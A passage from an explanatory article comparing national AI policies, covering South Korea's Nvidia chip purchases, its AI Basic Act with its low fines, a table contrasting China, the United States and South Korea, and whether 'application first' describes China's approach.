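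Unlike China, South Korea can buy the best American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 over several years, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If they were all B200s, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, they would provide about 585 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is more than a quarter of China's official total for June 2026, in a country with less than 4% of China's population. The real figure will be lower, because some of the chips are less powerful. South Korea's two big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, also give it some bargaining power with Nvidia.

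The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is a general law of the kind that neither China nor the United States has. It covers government support for AI as well as its risks:

- **Labels.** Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and mark what it produces.
- **High-impact uses.** Systems for purposes such as healthcare, hiring and lending need risk management and human oversight.
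- **Very large models.** Developers must assess and reduce safety risks if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. About 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of full speed, would take two months to do that many.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could easily afford the fine, so for now the act works mainly as a statement of what the government expects.

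### Where "application first" misleads

| | China | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goals | Wide use and self-reliance | Technological dominance and faster adoption | A place among the top three AI powers |
| Money | State funds, state banks and large companies | Mostly private investment | About 10 trillion won of public money for 2026, plus large companies |
| Role of the state | Planner, investor, owner and customer | Removes rules, controls exports, buys some stakes | Funds models and buys chips |
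| Openness | Encourages open models but doesn't require them | Encourages open models, though leading laboratories keep their best ones closed | Supports teams that publish their models |
| Regulation | Many binding rules, especially on content | No general federal law | One general law with low fines |

Arcesati draws roughly the usual contrast, in which China applies AI while the United States pursues superintelligence. This fits what leading American AI companies say about their aims, but it is less accurate for the federal government, whose plan covers adoption, or for ordinary American businesses, which mostly want software that saves them money.

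In China, the phrase accurately describes the government's instructions to ministries and provinces. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan puts broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. But it notes that the government now wants to "lead" global economic governance, whereas the 2021 plan's stated goal was only active participation. Companies such as DeepSeek, which openly wants to build AGI, are free to pursue frontier AI with the government's approval.

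"Application first" is least accurate as a description of Chinese public spending. AI Plus includes little money for companies that use AI, while Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional support for chip companies.
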